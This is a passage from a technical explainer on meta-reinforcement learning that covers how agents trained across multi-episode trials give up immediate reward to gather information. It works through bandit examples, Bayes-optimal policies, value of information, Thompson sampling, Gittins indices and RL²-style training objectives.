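# How trained agents give up immediate reward to learn for later episodes

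## What does it mean for an agent to invest in its own later learning?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most programs trained this way end up trying to do well on every attempt, but some accept less reward on their first attempts at a new problem because what they learn lets them get more on later ones.

The usual illustration is a maze. A program gets two attempts to find a target in a maze it has never seen. It spends the first searching the corridors and the second walking straight to the target. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) ran this experiment with a neural network. They trained it on 1,000 small, randomly generated mazes, giving it 1 point for reaching the target and taking away 0.04 points for every time step, then tested it on 1,000 other mazes. In their best training run, the average successful route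 took 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second route was no longer than the first.

### Agents, episodes and trials

The program is the agent, and its environment is whatever it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a textbook-length overview, describes a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. The policy is the rule that turns the internal state into an action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the sum averaged over chance outcomes.

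An episode is one attempt at a task, and its return is the total reward the agent receives during it. A task is one fixed environment, such as a particular maze. Another common example is a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") that pay out at different, unknown rates. In a bandit, a single pull counts as an episode. A trial is a series of episodes on the same task, during which the agent keeps its memory. For example, Duan and colleagues carried the network's memory over from the first attempt at a maze to the second and wiped it before the next maze.

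Designers draw the training tasks at random from a larger collection, called the task distribution. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Every home has a different kitchen, and the robot has to find out where the pots and spices are kept. One kitchen is a task, the range of kitchens the robot may encounter is the task distribution, and cooking one dinner would be an episode.

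Exploration means acting to find out about the task, and exploitation means acting on what the agent has already found out. They compete, since a bandit player who keeps pulling the best arm so far learns nothing about the others. Training determines how much later episodes count, and designers often set this with a cross-episode discount, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the reward of each later episode. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.6 by default for agents built on a language model, so a success in the second episode counts for 0.6 of a success in the first, and a success in the third for 0.36. At zero, only the current episode counts. A policy that maximises only the current episode's return is called myopic.

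### Learning by weights and learning by memory

The word "learning" covers two processes here. One is training, which changes a neural network's many adjustable numbers, called weights, a little at a time in response to rewards. This is slow. According to Beck and colleagues, a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions with the environment to solve a toy problem where the agent has to walk to an unknown point on a circle.

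The other process leaves the weights unchanged. The agent keeps a record of its observations, actions and rewards during the trial and uses it to choose the next action, so its behaviour changes as the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks this way. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the sign of this process is that performance on an unfamiliar task improves as the record grows while the weights stay frozen. The network of Duan and colleagues holds its record in its internal activity. The agents of Jiang and colleagues hold theirs as text, which consists of transcripts of earlier attempts and a reflection that the model writes after each one.

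Meta-reinforcement learning uses two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the agent's weights over many trials on many tasks. In the inner loop, which runs within each trial, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts only through its memory. An agent that gives up reward early in a trial does so to store information it can use in later episodes.

### A working definition

Papers describe this behaviour as forgoing early reward, or as exploring first and exploiting later, and those phrases leave its edges open. The definition below is a working one and comes from none of them. An agent invests in later episodes when four conditions hold:

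1. Given what the agent has observed so far, some other policy open to it has a higher expected return in the current episode.
2. The action it takes instead yields information about the task.
3. That information raises the expected return of later episodes in the trial.
4. The behaviour fades when no later episodes remain.

The first condition compares the agent with the best myopic policy that starts from the same observations. Someone with a map of a maze would do better than any newcomer, but the newcomer doesn't give up reward by lacking a map. The conditions also don't require the sacrifice to be worthwhile. An agent can give up too much reward for information, and whether the later gain outweighs the early loss depends largely on how many episodes remain.

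*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) trains an agent in mazes where exploring lowers its expected immediate reward. Each maze contains three goals, and only the first goal the agent touches in an episode counts. The agent can see the goals but cannot tell which are good. Each has a 30% chance of giving +1 and otherwise gives −1. Touching an untried goal is therefore worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 on average, while spinning on the spot gives 0, so an agent that maximizes only the current episode's reward never touches a goal. An agent with several episodes left can touch an untried goal, remember the result, and return to the goal in every later episode if it is good. In the last episode, it has no reason to try an untried goal because it cannot use what it learns. The trained agent's cumulative reward drops substantially before it rises, and ends at 0.47 on average; perfect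 play would reach at most 0.64.

By the same measure, Duan and colleagues' maze is a doubtful case. Every step carries a penalty, so searching as quickly as possible is the best policy for the first attempt and also good preparation for the second. The shorter second routes are therefore evidence that the agent has memory, but not that it gave up reward to learn. It would be giving up reward if it saw the target and then spent ten more steps checking for a shorter route, losing 0.4 points.

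An agent that explores early gives up reward only if the training objective counts that early reward. Beck and colleagues write the objective with a number K, the index of the first episode whose return counts. At K = 0 every episode counts. A larger K gives the agent an initial exploration period whose return is not counted, which they note encourages more risk-taking. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) uses the first episode of a trial for gathering information and aims to maximise the return of the episodes after it. An agent trained this way may explore in the first episode just as an investing agent would, but it gives up no reward that its training counted.

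The condition about fading needs care because exploration also fades when the agent runs out of things to find out. An agent that has tried every arm fifty times will stop sampling the bad ones whether or not more pulls are coming. To tell these two causes apart, an experimenter has to hold the agent's knowledge fixed and vary the number of episodes left. Norman and Clune train one policy to explore and another to exploit, then test different switching points on fresh environments and keep the one with the highest total reward. A search built in by the designers, not the network, therefore decides when exploration stops.

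### Behaviour that looks similar

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to add randomness. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. This resembles investment in that random actions give up reward and sometimes reveal something useful. But with a fixed ε, the agent explores as often on the last pull as on the first, and a random choice is as likely to pick an arm with a long losing record as an untried one. The rule also ignores what the agent learned from earlier, similar tasks about where to look, as *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. In a bandit comparison by Duan and colleagues, with ten arms and 500 pulls, ε-greedy collected 408 points on average, while the Gittins index, a rule that takes into account what each pull may reveal, collected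 438.

Randomness that responds to evidence is harder to classify. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained an agent on three-armed bandits with the cross-episode discount at zero, so that later episodes had no effect on how training scored an action. The agent still explored, choosing almost at random at first and more consistently as it gained experience, with no appreciable loss of performance. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the network produces varied guesses about each arm's payoff while evidence is thin and acts on whichever guess it has just produced, but they acknowledge that they have no theoretical basis for this explanation. Nothing in the training tied the exploration to the number of episodes remaining. Under the working definition, it counts as investment only if a test shows it fading as the end approaches.

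A poor early score may also mean that the agent is bad at the task. Norman and Clune tested several methods in a grid world where the agent cannot see its surroundings and two thirds of the hidden rewards are negative. One of them, HyperX, moved more than its closest rivals and lost some reward in the first episode, which looks like giving up reward to explore. But most of its steps led to squares it had already visited, and it failed to use what it had found in later episodes. Its total reward over ten episodes averaged −0.2, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by never moving. Other studies found more obvious failures. Rentschler and Roberts saw agents waste time walking into walls, and Duan and colleagues' agent occasionally lost track of the target and kept searching for it in the second attempt.

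Sacrifices within a single episode are a separate case, which ordinary reinforcement learning already covers. A chess player who gives up a knight to force checkmate ten moves later loses nothing over the whole game, and a policy that considered only that game would make the same move. This also holds when the benefit comes from information. *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* proposes starting every episode with a short period in which all rewards are zero, so that a robot arm could shake itself and wiggle around. The robot would use what it learned minutes later in the same episode. The essay distinguishes this from an agent that pursues a long plan to raise its reward in future episodes by giving up reward in the present one.

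The distinction between investing in later learning and working for a delayed reward depends on how designers divide experience into episodes. Beck and colleagues describe a formal version of the problem that treats a whole trial as one long episode in which the agent's task is hidden. In that version, every investment is a case of delayed reward. The distinction still matters in practice, because an agent that maximises the return of each attempt separately will make the chess sacrifice but will never touch an untried goal in the mazes of Norman and Clune.

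### Information as a means

Designers can also reward exploration directly with a curiosity bonus, which adds reward for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. HyperX adds a bonus for visiting novel states during training and shrinks it to zero by the end. While the bonus lasts, the agent is rewarded immediately for reaching a new corner of the maze, so it gives up less training reward by exploring, perhaps none. A bonus can also keep rewarding the agent when nothing useful is left to learn. In the standard example, the "noisy TV", a screen shows random static that is never predictable, so an agent rewarded for surprise can collect reward forever by watching it.

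An investing agent gets no reward for information itself. Information is valuable to it only instrumentally, for the extra reward it makes possible later. Rentschler and Roberts describe a child who plays repeated rounds of hide-and-seek and looks in unfamiliar places "not out of intrinsic curiosity" but because knowing them may help her win later rounds. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about the method of Duan and colleagues, whose objective consists only of reward over several episodes. The agent's need to explore a new task quickly comes from that objective.

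The difference would show in the three-goal mazes. Suppose the first goal the agent touches gives a reward of +1, the highest possible. Trying the other two could then gain it nothing, except perhaps a shorter path. An agent that seeks information only as a means to reward should ignore them, while an agent with a large enough novelty bonus would still visit them.

The four conditions describe only behaviour and leave open what happens inside the agent. Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information". The working definition deliberately omits the aim, because a network could meet all four conditions either by working out what exploring the maze would be worth or through a habit that training has left in its weights, and its scores could be the same either way.

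## When is it worth giving up reward now for information?

An agent gains by giving up reward for information when the extra reward it can expect in later episodes exceeds the reward it loses now. In a small enough problem, both amounts are easy to work out by hand.

Suppose a bandit has two arms. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull in every task. The uncertain arm gives 1 on every pull in 30% of tasks and 0 on every pull in the other 70%. The agent knows these odds but doesn't know which kind of task it is in. It would find out by pulling the uncertain arm once.

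The uncertain arm gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average, so testing it gives up 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 compared with pulling the safe arm. If the test gives 1, the agent can stay with the uncertain arm and collect 0.5 more in every later episode. If it gives 0, the agent goes back to the safe arm. Since the test gives 1 only 30% of the time, it gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average for each later episode. In a trial of two episodes, the agent would give up 0.2 to gain 0.15, so the test isn't worth it. In a trial of three, the gain rises to 0.3 and the test is worth it.

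Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how common the good tasks are. If the uncertain arm gave a reward on only 10% of tasks, testing it would lose 0.4 in expected immediate reward and gain 0.05 per later episode, so it would be worthwhile only in a trial of at least ten episodes. At 45%, two episodes would be enough. Above 50%, the uncertain arm is the better choice even for a single episode, so a myopic agent would also pull it, and doing so would give up no expected immediate reward.

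### Acting on a belief

In this calculation, the agent doesn't know which task it is facing, so it holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible task. At the start of a trial, the belief matches the task distribution, here 30% for a good task and 70% for a bad one. After each observation, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each task by the chance of seeing that observation on that task, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the uncertain arm gives a reward of 0, which never happens on a good task, the probability of a good task becomes 0.3 × 0 = 0. Pulling the safe arm leaves the belief unchanged, because that arm gives the same reward on every task.

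Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation and reward depend only on the current situation and action. An agent that doesn't know its task can be modeled this way if its knowledge counts as part of the situation, since its best action also depends on what it has seen so far. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit this idea to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba, and call the physical situation together with the information gathered the "hyperstate". Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use the now common name, Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, for the resulting model and represent the information as the full history of states, actions and rewards. In a bandit problem the physical situation never changes, so the hyperstate is just the information.

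The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return in this enlarged problem. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, describes it as the behaviour that yields the highest expected total reward over the agent's entire interaction with an uncertain world, given the range of environments it is likely to meet. Reward collected while learning counts in full. For a bandit, the value of this policy satisfies an equation that refers back to itself:

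V(b, n) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ × Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b′, n − 1) ]

V(b, n) is the highest total reward that an agent with belief b can expect from n remaining episodes. The action a is the choice of an arm, and the max is taken over arms to make the bracket as large as possible. The first term in the bracket, r(b, a), is the reward the agent expects in this episode, averaged over tasks according to its belief. The factor γ (gamma) is the cross-episode discount. The sum covers every observation o that could follow the action, each weighted by its probability under the current belief. The agent's belief after updating on o is b′, and V(b′, n − 1) is the most reward it can expect from the remaining episodes. With no episodes left, V is zero.

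In the equation, learning matters only through the updated belief b′. An agent with a more precise belief can sometimes choose better and so expect more reward from the remaining episodes.

To solve the equation, one starts at the last episode and works backwards. With γ at 1 and a belief of 30%:

- With one episode left, the safe arm is worth 0.5 and the uncertain arm 0.3, so the best value is 0.5.
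- With two left, the safe arm is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The uncertain arm is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- With three left, the safe arm is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The uncertain arm is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

The agent's belief is the same in all three cases, but the best action depends on how many episodes are left. This meets the fourth condition of the working definition, because the agent stops testing when too few episodes remain, even though it still has something to learn.

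Lidayan and colleagues write that the optimal policy must "plan through its own learning", but it doesn't have to learn everything. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or lose 5 by visiting a neighbouring bush, which is the richer food source on 10% of tasks. If future rewards count for enough, the best policy is to check the bush and come back if it is empty. If they count for little, the best policy is to stay and eat, and the caterpillar never learns whether the bush was better. Similarly, a Bayes-optimal agent with two episodes in the two-arm bandit misses the better arm on 30% of tasks. Its policy is optimal only in the sense that it does best on average over all tasks.

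### What a piece of information is worth

Decision analysts use the same reasoning to value information. Howard's *Information Value Theory* uses probabilities and economic stakes to assign a number to eliminating or reducing any uncertainty. The number is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of deciding without it. In the two-arm bandit, an agent that knows its task averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 per episode, while an agent that doesn't know gets 0.5 from the safe arm. The difference is the 0.15 from before, which is the most reward the agent should give up per later episode to learn its task.

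Information has no value if it cannot change a decision, so the amount an agent learns is a poor measure of how useful the learning is. Suppose the uncertain arm gave a reward of 0.4 on good tasks instead of 1. A test would remove just as much uncertainty, but the agent would pull the safe arm whatever the result.

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information for a learning agent as the optimal value of its current position given everything it has observed, minus the optimal value of the same position under its initial belief. Suppose the agent tests the uncertain arm in the first of four episodes. If the arm pays 1, the agent can expect 3 from the remaining three episodes, against 1.6 with its initial belief, so the information is worth 1.4. If the arm pays 0, the agent can expect 1.5, so the information is worth −0.1. This value is negative because the agent with the initial belief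 could still hope for a good task.

In this example, the information from the test is worth 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.35 on average. That is less than three later episodes at 0.15 each, because the comparison is with an agent that can still run the test in the second episode. The agent gives up 0.2 of immediate reward to run the test, so it gains 0.15 by testing now rather than one episode later.

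Most real tests are less conclusive than this one. Suppose the uncertain arm gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls on good tasks and on 20% of pulls on bad ones, with good tasks still making up 30%. A pull then gives an average reward of 0.38, so the agent gives up 0.12 by testing the arm. After one success, the agent's belief that the task is good rises from 30% to 63%, and the arm's expected reward rises to 0.58, slightly more than the safe arm's. If the agent committed to whichever arm looked better after a single pull, the test would gain only 0.03 per later episode, and the trial would have to last six episodes for the test to be worthwhile.

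But the agent can go on learning. If the second pull fails, its belief drops back to 30% and it can return to the safe arm. When the equation includes this option, the test is already worthwhile with four episodes (an expected total of 2.008 against 2). The first pull is valuable partly because its result helps the agent decide whether to make a second.

### How much later episodes must count

A cross-episode discount γ below 1 shrinks the later gains but not the reward given up by testing. In the original two-arm bandit with three episodes, the test is worthwhile if 0.15γ + 0.15γ² is greater than 0.2, which holds when γ is above about 0.76. With four episodes the threshold falls to about 0.65. If the trial never ends, the later gains add up to 0.15γ / (1 − γ), and the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57.

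We can understand the 4/7 by imagining that the trial continues with probability γ after every episode and otherwise stops. An agent that maximises expected undiscounted reward in this trial faces the same problem as an agent with discount γ in an endless one. The expected number of later episodes is γ / (1 − γ). At γ = 4/7 this is 4/3, which is how many gains of 0.15 it takes to make up for the 0.2 given up.

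If the discount factor is below 4/7, no number of episodes makes the test worthwhile. If it is slightly above 4/7, the test is worthwhile only in a long trial. At 0.6, the default that Jiang and colleagues use for their language-model agents, the trial needs at least six episodes. These thresholds assume that the agent always uses what it finds. An agent that sometimes goes back to the wrong arm would need a longer trial or a higher discount factor.

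### Rules that leave out the value of information

Many simpler rules choose actions from the agent's current belief without accounting for how that belief might improve. One such rule, certainty equivalence, treats the agent's average estimates as if they were true. In the two-arm bandit, the uncertain arm has an average payoff of 0.3, so the agent pulls the safe arm. This reveals nothing about the uncertain arm, so the estimate stays at 0.3 and the agent always pulls the safe arm, even in a trial of a thousand episodes. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, which had already pointed out that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, an agent following the rule may never collect the evidence needed to recognise it. Lidayan and colleagues model many standard reinforcement-learning algorithms this way, including policy gradients and Q-learning. They see this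 as the reason designers so often add curiosity bonuses, which make up for the value of information that the algorithms leave out.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does explore. The agent draws one task at random according to its belief and takes the best action for that task. In the two-arm bandit, it draws the good task 30% of the time and pulls the uncertain arm. Otherwise it pulls the safe arm. It draws again in each episode until it has pulled the uncertain arm, which reveals the task.

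The number of episodes left plays no part in this rule. An agent using it tests the uncertain arm 30% of the time even in the last episode, when the result is useless. In a long trial it tests too late: after three episodes, it still hasn't tried the uncertain arm in 34% of trials. The average total rewards, with no discount, are:

| Episodes in the trial | Always the safe arm | Test in the first episode | Thompson sampling |
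|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | 5.82 |

Over ten episodes, Thompson sampling gets most of the benefit of testing. Over three, it does slightly worse than never testing at all.

A third arm makes the limitation clearer. Suppose it always gives a reward of 0.4 and also displays whether the uncertain arm is good on this task. Pulling it gives up 0.1 of expected reward, half as much as testing the uncertain arm, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the display arm first even in a trial of two episodes. An agent using Thompson sampling never pulls the display arm, because it acts as if its guess about the task were correct. If it guesses that the uncertain arm is good, it pulls that arm, and otherwise it pulls the safe arm. Thompson sampling gathers information only when an action that might be the best one also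 reveals something.

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe how a designer who knows the best action for each task can train a network to predict that action without telling it which task it is on. In the two-arm bandit, an expert that knows the task pulls the uncertain arm on 30% of tasks, so the network learns to pull it 30% of the time until it has evidence. The expert never needs to look for information, so the network has no example of information-gathering to copy. Ortega and colleagues note that learning a Bayes-optimal policy is far more challenging, because nobody has the right actions to use as examples.

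Rentschler and Roberts suspect their bandit agents do something close to Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling doesn't count as investment under the working definition, because it keeps exploring when no later episodes remain.

Other rules weigh information directly. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) cites Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling, which trades off information gained against regret, the reward lost by not taking the best action. Under such a rule, the information from the display arm counts in favour of pulling it.

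### Why the exact answer is usually out of reach

The value equation solves the exploration problem in principle, but the computation grows quickly with the number of decisions. Duff and Barto give the example of a person who has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants as many heads as possible. Each flip can go four ways, since either coin can land heads or tails, so twenty flips have more than a trillion possible histories.

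Many of these histories lead to the same belief. Ortega and colleagues point out that when predicting a coin, heads followed by tails leaves the same belief as tails followed by heads, so only the counts matter. After twenty flips, there are only 1,771 possible sets of counts with two coins, but about 69 billion with ten. When actions also move the agent, as in a maze, it has to track its position as well as what it has learned about the layout. For such problems, Duff and Barto say the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

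In the 1970s, Gittins showed that under certain conditions an agent can solve a bandit problem by scoring each arm separately and then pulling the arm with the highest score, so the ten-coin problem becomes ten one-coin problems. The lecture slides *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning* (2021) explain that the score depends only on the arm's own state, which here means the results the agent has seen from that arm.

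Duff and Barto define this score, the Gittins index, as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that any rule for when to stop pulling the arm can achieve. For the uncertain arm, the best rule is to stop if the first pull gives no reward and otherwise to continue forever. The expected discounted reward is 0.3 / (1 − γ). The expected discounted time is 1 + 0.3γ / (1 − γ), since the first pull always happens and the later ones happen only on good tasks. The index is therefore 0.3 / (1 − 0.7γ).

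At γ = 0 the index is 0.3, the arm's average payoff, so a myopic agent values the arm at only that amount. At γ = 4/7 the index reaches 0.5, the index of the safe arm, which agrees with the threshold for endless trials. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.81, so an agent should prefer the untried uncertain arm to a guaranteed 0.8 per episode.

According to *Gittins Allocation Indices*, the method works only when the aim is to maximise discounted reward, so it doesn't cover a trial with a fixed number of episodes, such as the three-episode version of the example. Duff and Barto add that the arms must be independent and that each arm must stay unchanged while the agent plays another. A maze breaks these conditions, since each step changes which places the agent can reach next.

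Outside such special cases, researchers use approximations. Duff and Barto describe one that plans a few steps ahead and then estimates the value of everything after that as if the agent's average beliefs were true. Planning one pull ahead is enough in the original two-arm bandit, because a single pull resolves the uncertainty. In the noisy version, the same method makes the agent decline the test in a four-episode trial, although testing is slightly better by the exact calculation. Duff and Barto themselves propose treating the choice of action in each situation as a small bandit and using the Gittins index there, but they offered no simulation results to support this.

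Duff's thesis keeps the full equation and estimates its solution from simulated experience, and he reports better performance than simple heuristics. The problem is still open, and doctoral students continue to work on it, including de Vries (2026) in *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In the approach of Ortega and colleagues, a network with memory learns to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy by training on many tasks, without anyone solving the equation.

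## How does training produce this when nobody rewards information?

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when more reward than usual follows it. If training also credits an action with reward from later episodes, exploratory actions become more likely when they improve those episodes, even if no part of the training measures information.

The simplest procedure that works this way is RL², which Duan and colleagues used in their maze. Its outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. RL² differs from normal training in what the network receives as input, when the designers clear its memory, and how much of the later reward they count.

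### The RL² procedure

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution and clear the network's memory.
2. Run a fixed number of episodes on that task. Each episode begins from a fresh starting state, but the task stays the same.
3. At every step, give the network the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag marking whether the episode has just ended.
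4. Keep the memory when an episode ends, so that the next one begins with whatever the network has stored.
5. After the last episode, clear the memory and draw a new task.
6. After a large batch of trials, adjust the weights to raise the expected total reward of a trial.

The first five steps contain the inner loop, and the sixth is the outer loop. The procedure needs many different tasks because, if training used only one maze, the outer loop would gradually store the route to the target in the weights, and the agent would have nothing to find out during a trial.

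The outer loop uses the reward to adjust the weights. The network also receives the reward as an input, which is how the agent finds out during a trial that an arm is good. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network in nearly the same way on two-armed bandits, with 100 pulls per trial and 20,000 trials, and then froze its weights. When they removed the reward from the inputs but kept the others, the agent performed at chance on every bandit task.

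The memory can be the internal activity that a recurrent network passes from one step to the next, as in the work of Duan and colleagues. It can also be a transformer's context, the past inputs that the network can look back over, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes.

### Following one update

The bandit with a display arm shows how credit moves from one episode to another. As before, the safe arm gives 0.5, the uncertain arm gives 1 on 30% of tasks and 0 on the rest, and the display arm gives 0.4 and shows whether the uncertain arm gives 1 or 0 on the current task. Each trial lasts two episodes.

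Suppose that, partway through training, the agent pulls the safe arm first in 80% of trials and the display arm first in 20%. In the second episode, it pulls the uncertain arm if the display has shown it to be good, and otherwise the safe arm. A batch of 1,000 trials would contain roughly the following:

| First pull | Task | Trials | Total reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
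| Display | Good | 60 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | +0.39 |
| Display | Bad | 140 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Safe | Either | 800 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | −0.01 |

The average total over the batch is 1.01. A policy-gradient algorithm, the type of outer loop Duan and colleagues used, changes the weights by

Δθ = α × Σₜ (Gₜ − b) × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

averaged over the batch. Here θ stands for the weights and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action aₜ more likely, given the history hₜ of everything the agent has observed in the trial. Gₜ is the reward that followed the action, and b is a baseline, here the average total. An action followed by more reward than the baseline becomes more likely, and an action followed by less becomes less likely.

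In 140 of the 200 trials, the display shows a bad task, the total reward falls below average, and the update wrongly makes the display arm less likely. But the updates from the 60 good trials are larger. The good trials contribute 60 × 0.39 = 23.4 in favour of the display arm, while the bad trials contribute 140 × 0.11 = 15.4 against it. The extra reward in the good trials all came in the second episode, from a different arm.

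If a single adjustable number sets the odds of the first pull and the learning rate is 1, this update raises the share of display pulls from 20% to about 20.1%. Reaching an even split would take about 130 such updates on average. A small batch could easily contain too few good tasks and lower the share instead, which is one reason the outer loop needs so much experience. For their bandits, Duan and colleagues used a batch size of 250,000 and up to 1,000 rounds of updates. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can change the policy, and it uses a second recurrent network as the baseline to predict the reward still to come.

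The first pull gets this credit only because the agent already uses the display well. If the agent pulled the safe arm in the second episode whatever the display showed, it would collect 0.9 in every display trial, and the same update would make it less likely to pull the display arm. The agent therefore has to learn to use information before the outer loop can train it to look for any.

When different tasks call for different strategies, an agent trained on the whole trial scores highest if it uses all the information it has received. Duan and colleagues write that the agent "is forced to integrate" this information, which is too strong, because the outer loop changes the agent in small steps and may settle on a worse strategy.

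### The trial as one long episode

To the outer loop, the end of an episode is a transition like any other. In the formal version that Beck and colleagues describe, the task stays hidden and this transition moves the agent back to a starting state. An algorithm that can learn to use memory to act well with hidden information can therefore solve this problem without modification.

Duan and colleagues trace the idea to dual control theory, which Feldbaum developed around 1960. The controller is "dual" because it steers both a system and its own estimate of the system's state.

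Treating the trial as one sequence also affects the discount. Duan and colleagues multiply by 0.99 at every step, including across the boundary between attempts, and use no separate cross-episode discount. In their best maze run, the two attempts together took about 91 steps on average, so at the first step of the trial the final reward of the second attempt counts for about 0.99⁹¹ ≈ 0.40 of its full value. If the first attempt uses its full limit of 250 steps, any reward in the second counts for less than 0.09 of its full value. A longer search in the first attempt therefore lowers the discounted value of the rewards it helps the agent earn in the second.

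To stop exploring at the right time, an agent also needs a way to tell how many episodes remain. Wang and colleagues give their bandit agent the number of the current pull as an input. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which trains an agent across a vast range of generated worlds, draws the number of attempts from one to six and gives the agent that number.

Rentschler and Roberts instead end the trial with a fixed probability, such as 1 in 30, after each episode. At 1 in 30, an agent can always expect 29 more episodes, however many it has played. Even the Bayes-optimal policy would then explore less only as it learned more, not because the end was near. Their agents therefore can't be tested for the fading that the working definition requires unless an experimenter trains them with a signal that announces the last episode.

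### The cross-episode return

Where later episodes have their own discount, the credit for an action combines two parts. Jiang and colleagues write it as

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σₘ γ^(m − n) × g(m)

G(n, t) is the cross-episode return of the action at step t of episode n. The first term, g(n, t), is the reward from that step to the end of the same episode. The sum covers every later episode m, and g(m) is that episode's whole return. Each g(m) is multiplied by the cross-episode discount γ, raised to the number of episodes between the action and the reward. A second discount can shrink delayed rewards within an episode, but it isn't necessary for the bandit.

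With γ at 0.6 and two episodes, the display arm's average cross-episode return is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79, and the safe arm's is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.80. Training on the same batch of trials that favoured the display arm without a discount would now make the agent slightly less likely to choose it. The display arm has the higher return only if γ is above 2/3. In a trial of three episodes, where the agent can use the answer twice, that threshold falls to about 0.46.

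Under this formula, training can also reinforce something that earns no reward itself. The language-model agents of Jiang and colleagues write a reflection after each failed attempt, and training credits that reflection with the reward of the next episode.

### Four objectives

Designers choose which episodes' rewards count, and how far back the credit for them reaches. The two choices give four common objectives.

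The first objective treats each episode separately, so γ is 0 and an action gets credit only for reward in its own episode. The second, which RL² uses, is the total reward over the trial. Norman and Clune contrast it with a third, which counts only reward from the last episode. The fourth, reward masking, counts reward from every episode except a few that the designers set aside for exploration.

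The table gives the expected value of each first pull in a three-episode trial with the same arms. The values are for an agent that plays the rest of the trial as well as it can under that objective, with no discount among the episodes that count.

| First pull | Each episode alone | Sum over the trial | Last episode only | First episode masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | **0.50** | 1.55 | **0.65** | 1.05 |
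| Uncertain | 0.30 | 1.60 | **0.65** | **1.30** |
| Display | 0.40 | **1.70** | **0.65** | **1.30** |

When each episode stands alone, the best first pull is the safe arm, because the other two give less immediately.

Under the sum, the best first pull is the display arm, which gives up 0.1 at first but gains 0.3 over the next two episodes. The uncertain arm reveals the same thing but gives up 0.2, so it comes second. Of the four objectives, only this one leads the agent both to give up reward that its training counts and to look for the way to learn that gives up the least. The same objective can also be described in terms of regret, the reward an agent misses by not knowing its task from the start. An agent that knew its task would average 1.95 here, so the display-first policy has a regret of 0.25 and always pulling the safe arm has a regret of 0.45. The agent's behaviour can't change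 the 1.95, so lowering regret is the same as raising the total. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses this version and notes that it allows early actions to sacrifice immediate reward.

If only the last episode counts, all three choices for the first pull are equally good. The agent can pull the safe arm first, find out about the task in the second episode, and still know the answer by the third. It has no reason to hurry or to avoid tests that give up reward.

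With the first episode masked, the agent should learn about the task immediately, because the second episode already counts. But it has no reason to prefer the display arm to the uncertain one. Even if the uncertain arm took away 10 points whenever it failed, trying it during the masked episode would not reduce the reward counted in training.

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, introduced masking as a change to RL². The network still receives every reward as an input during the exploration episodes, so it can learn from them within the trial. When the outer loop computes the return, it replaces those rewards with zeros:

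R(i) = Σⱼ γʲ × r(j) × χ(j)

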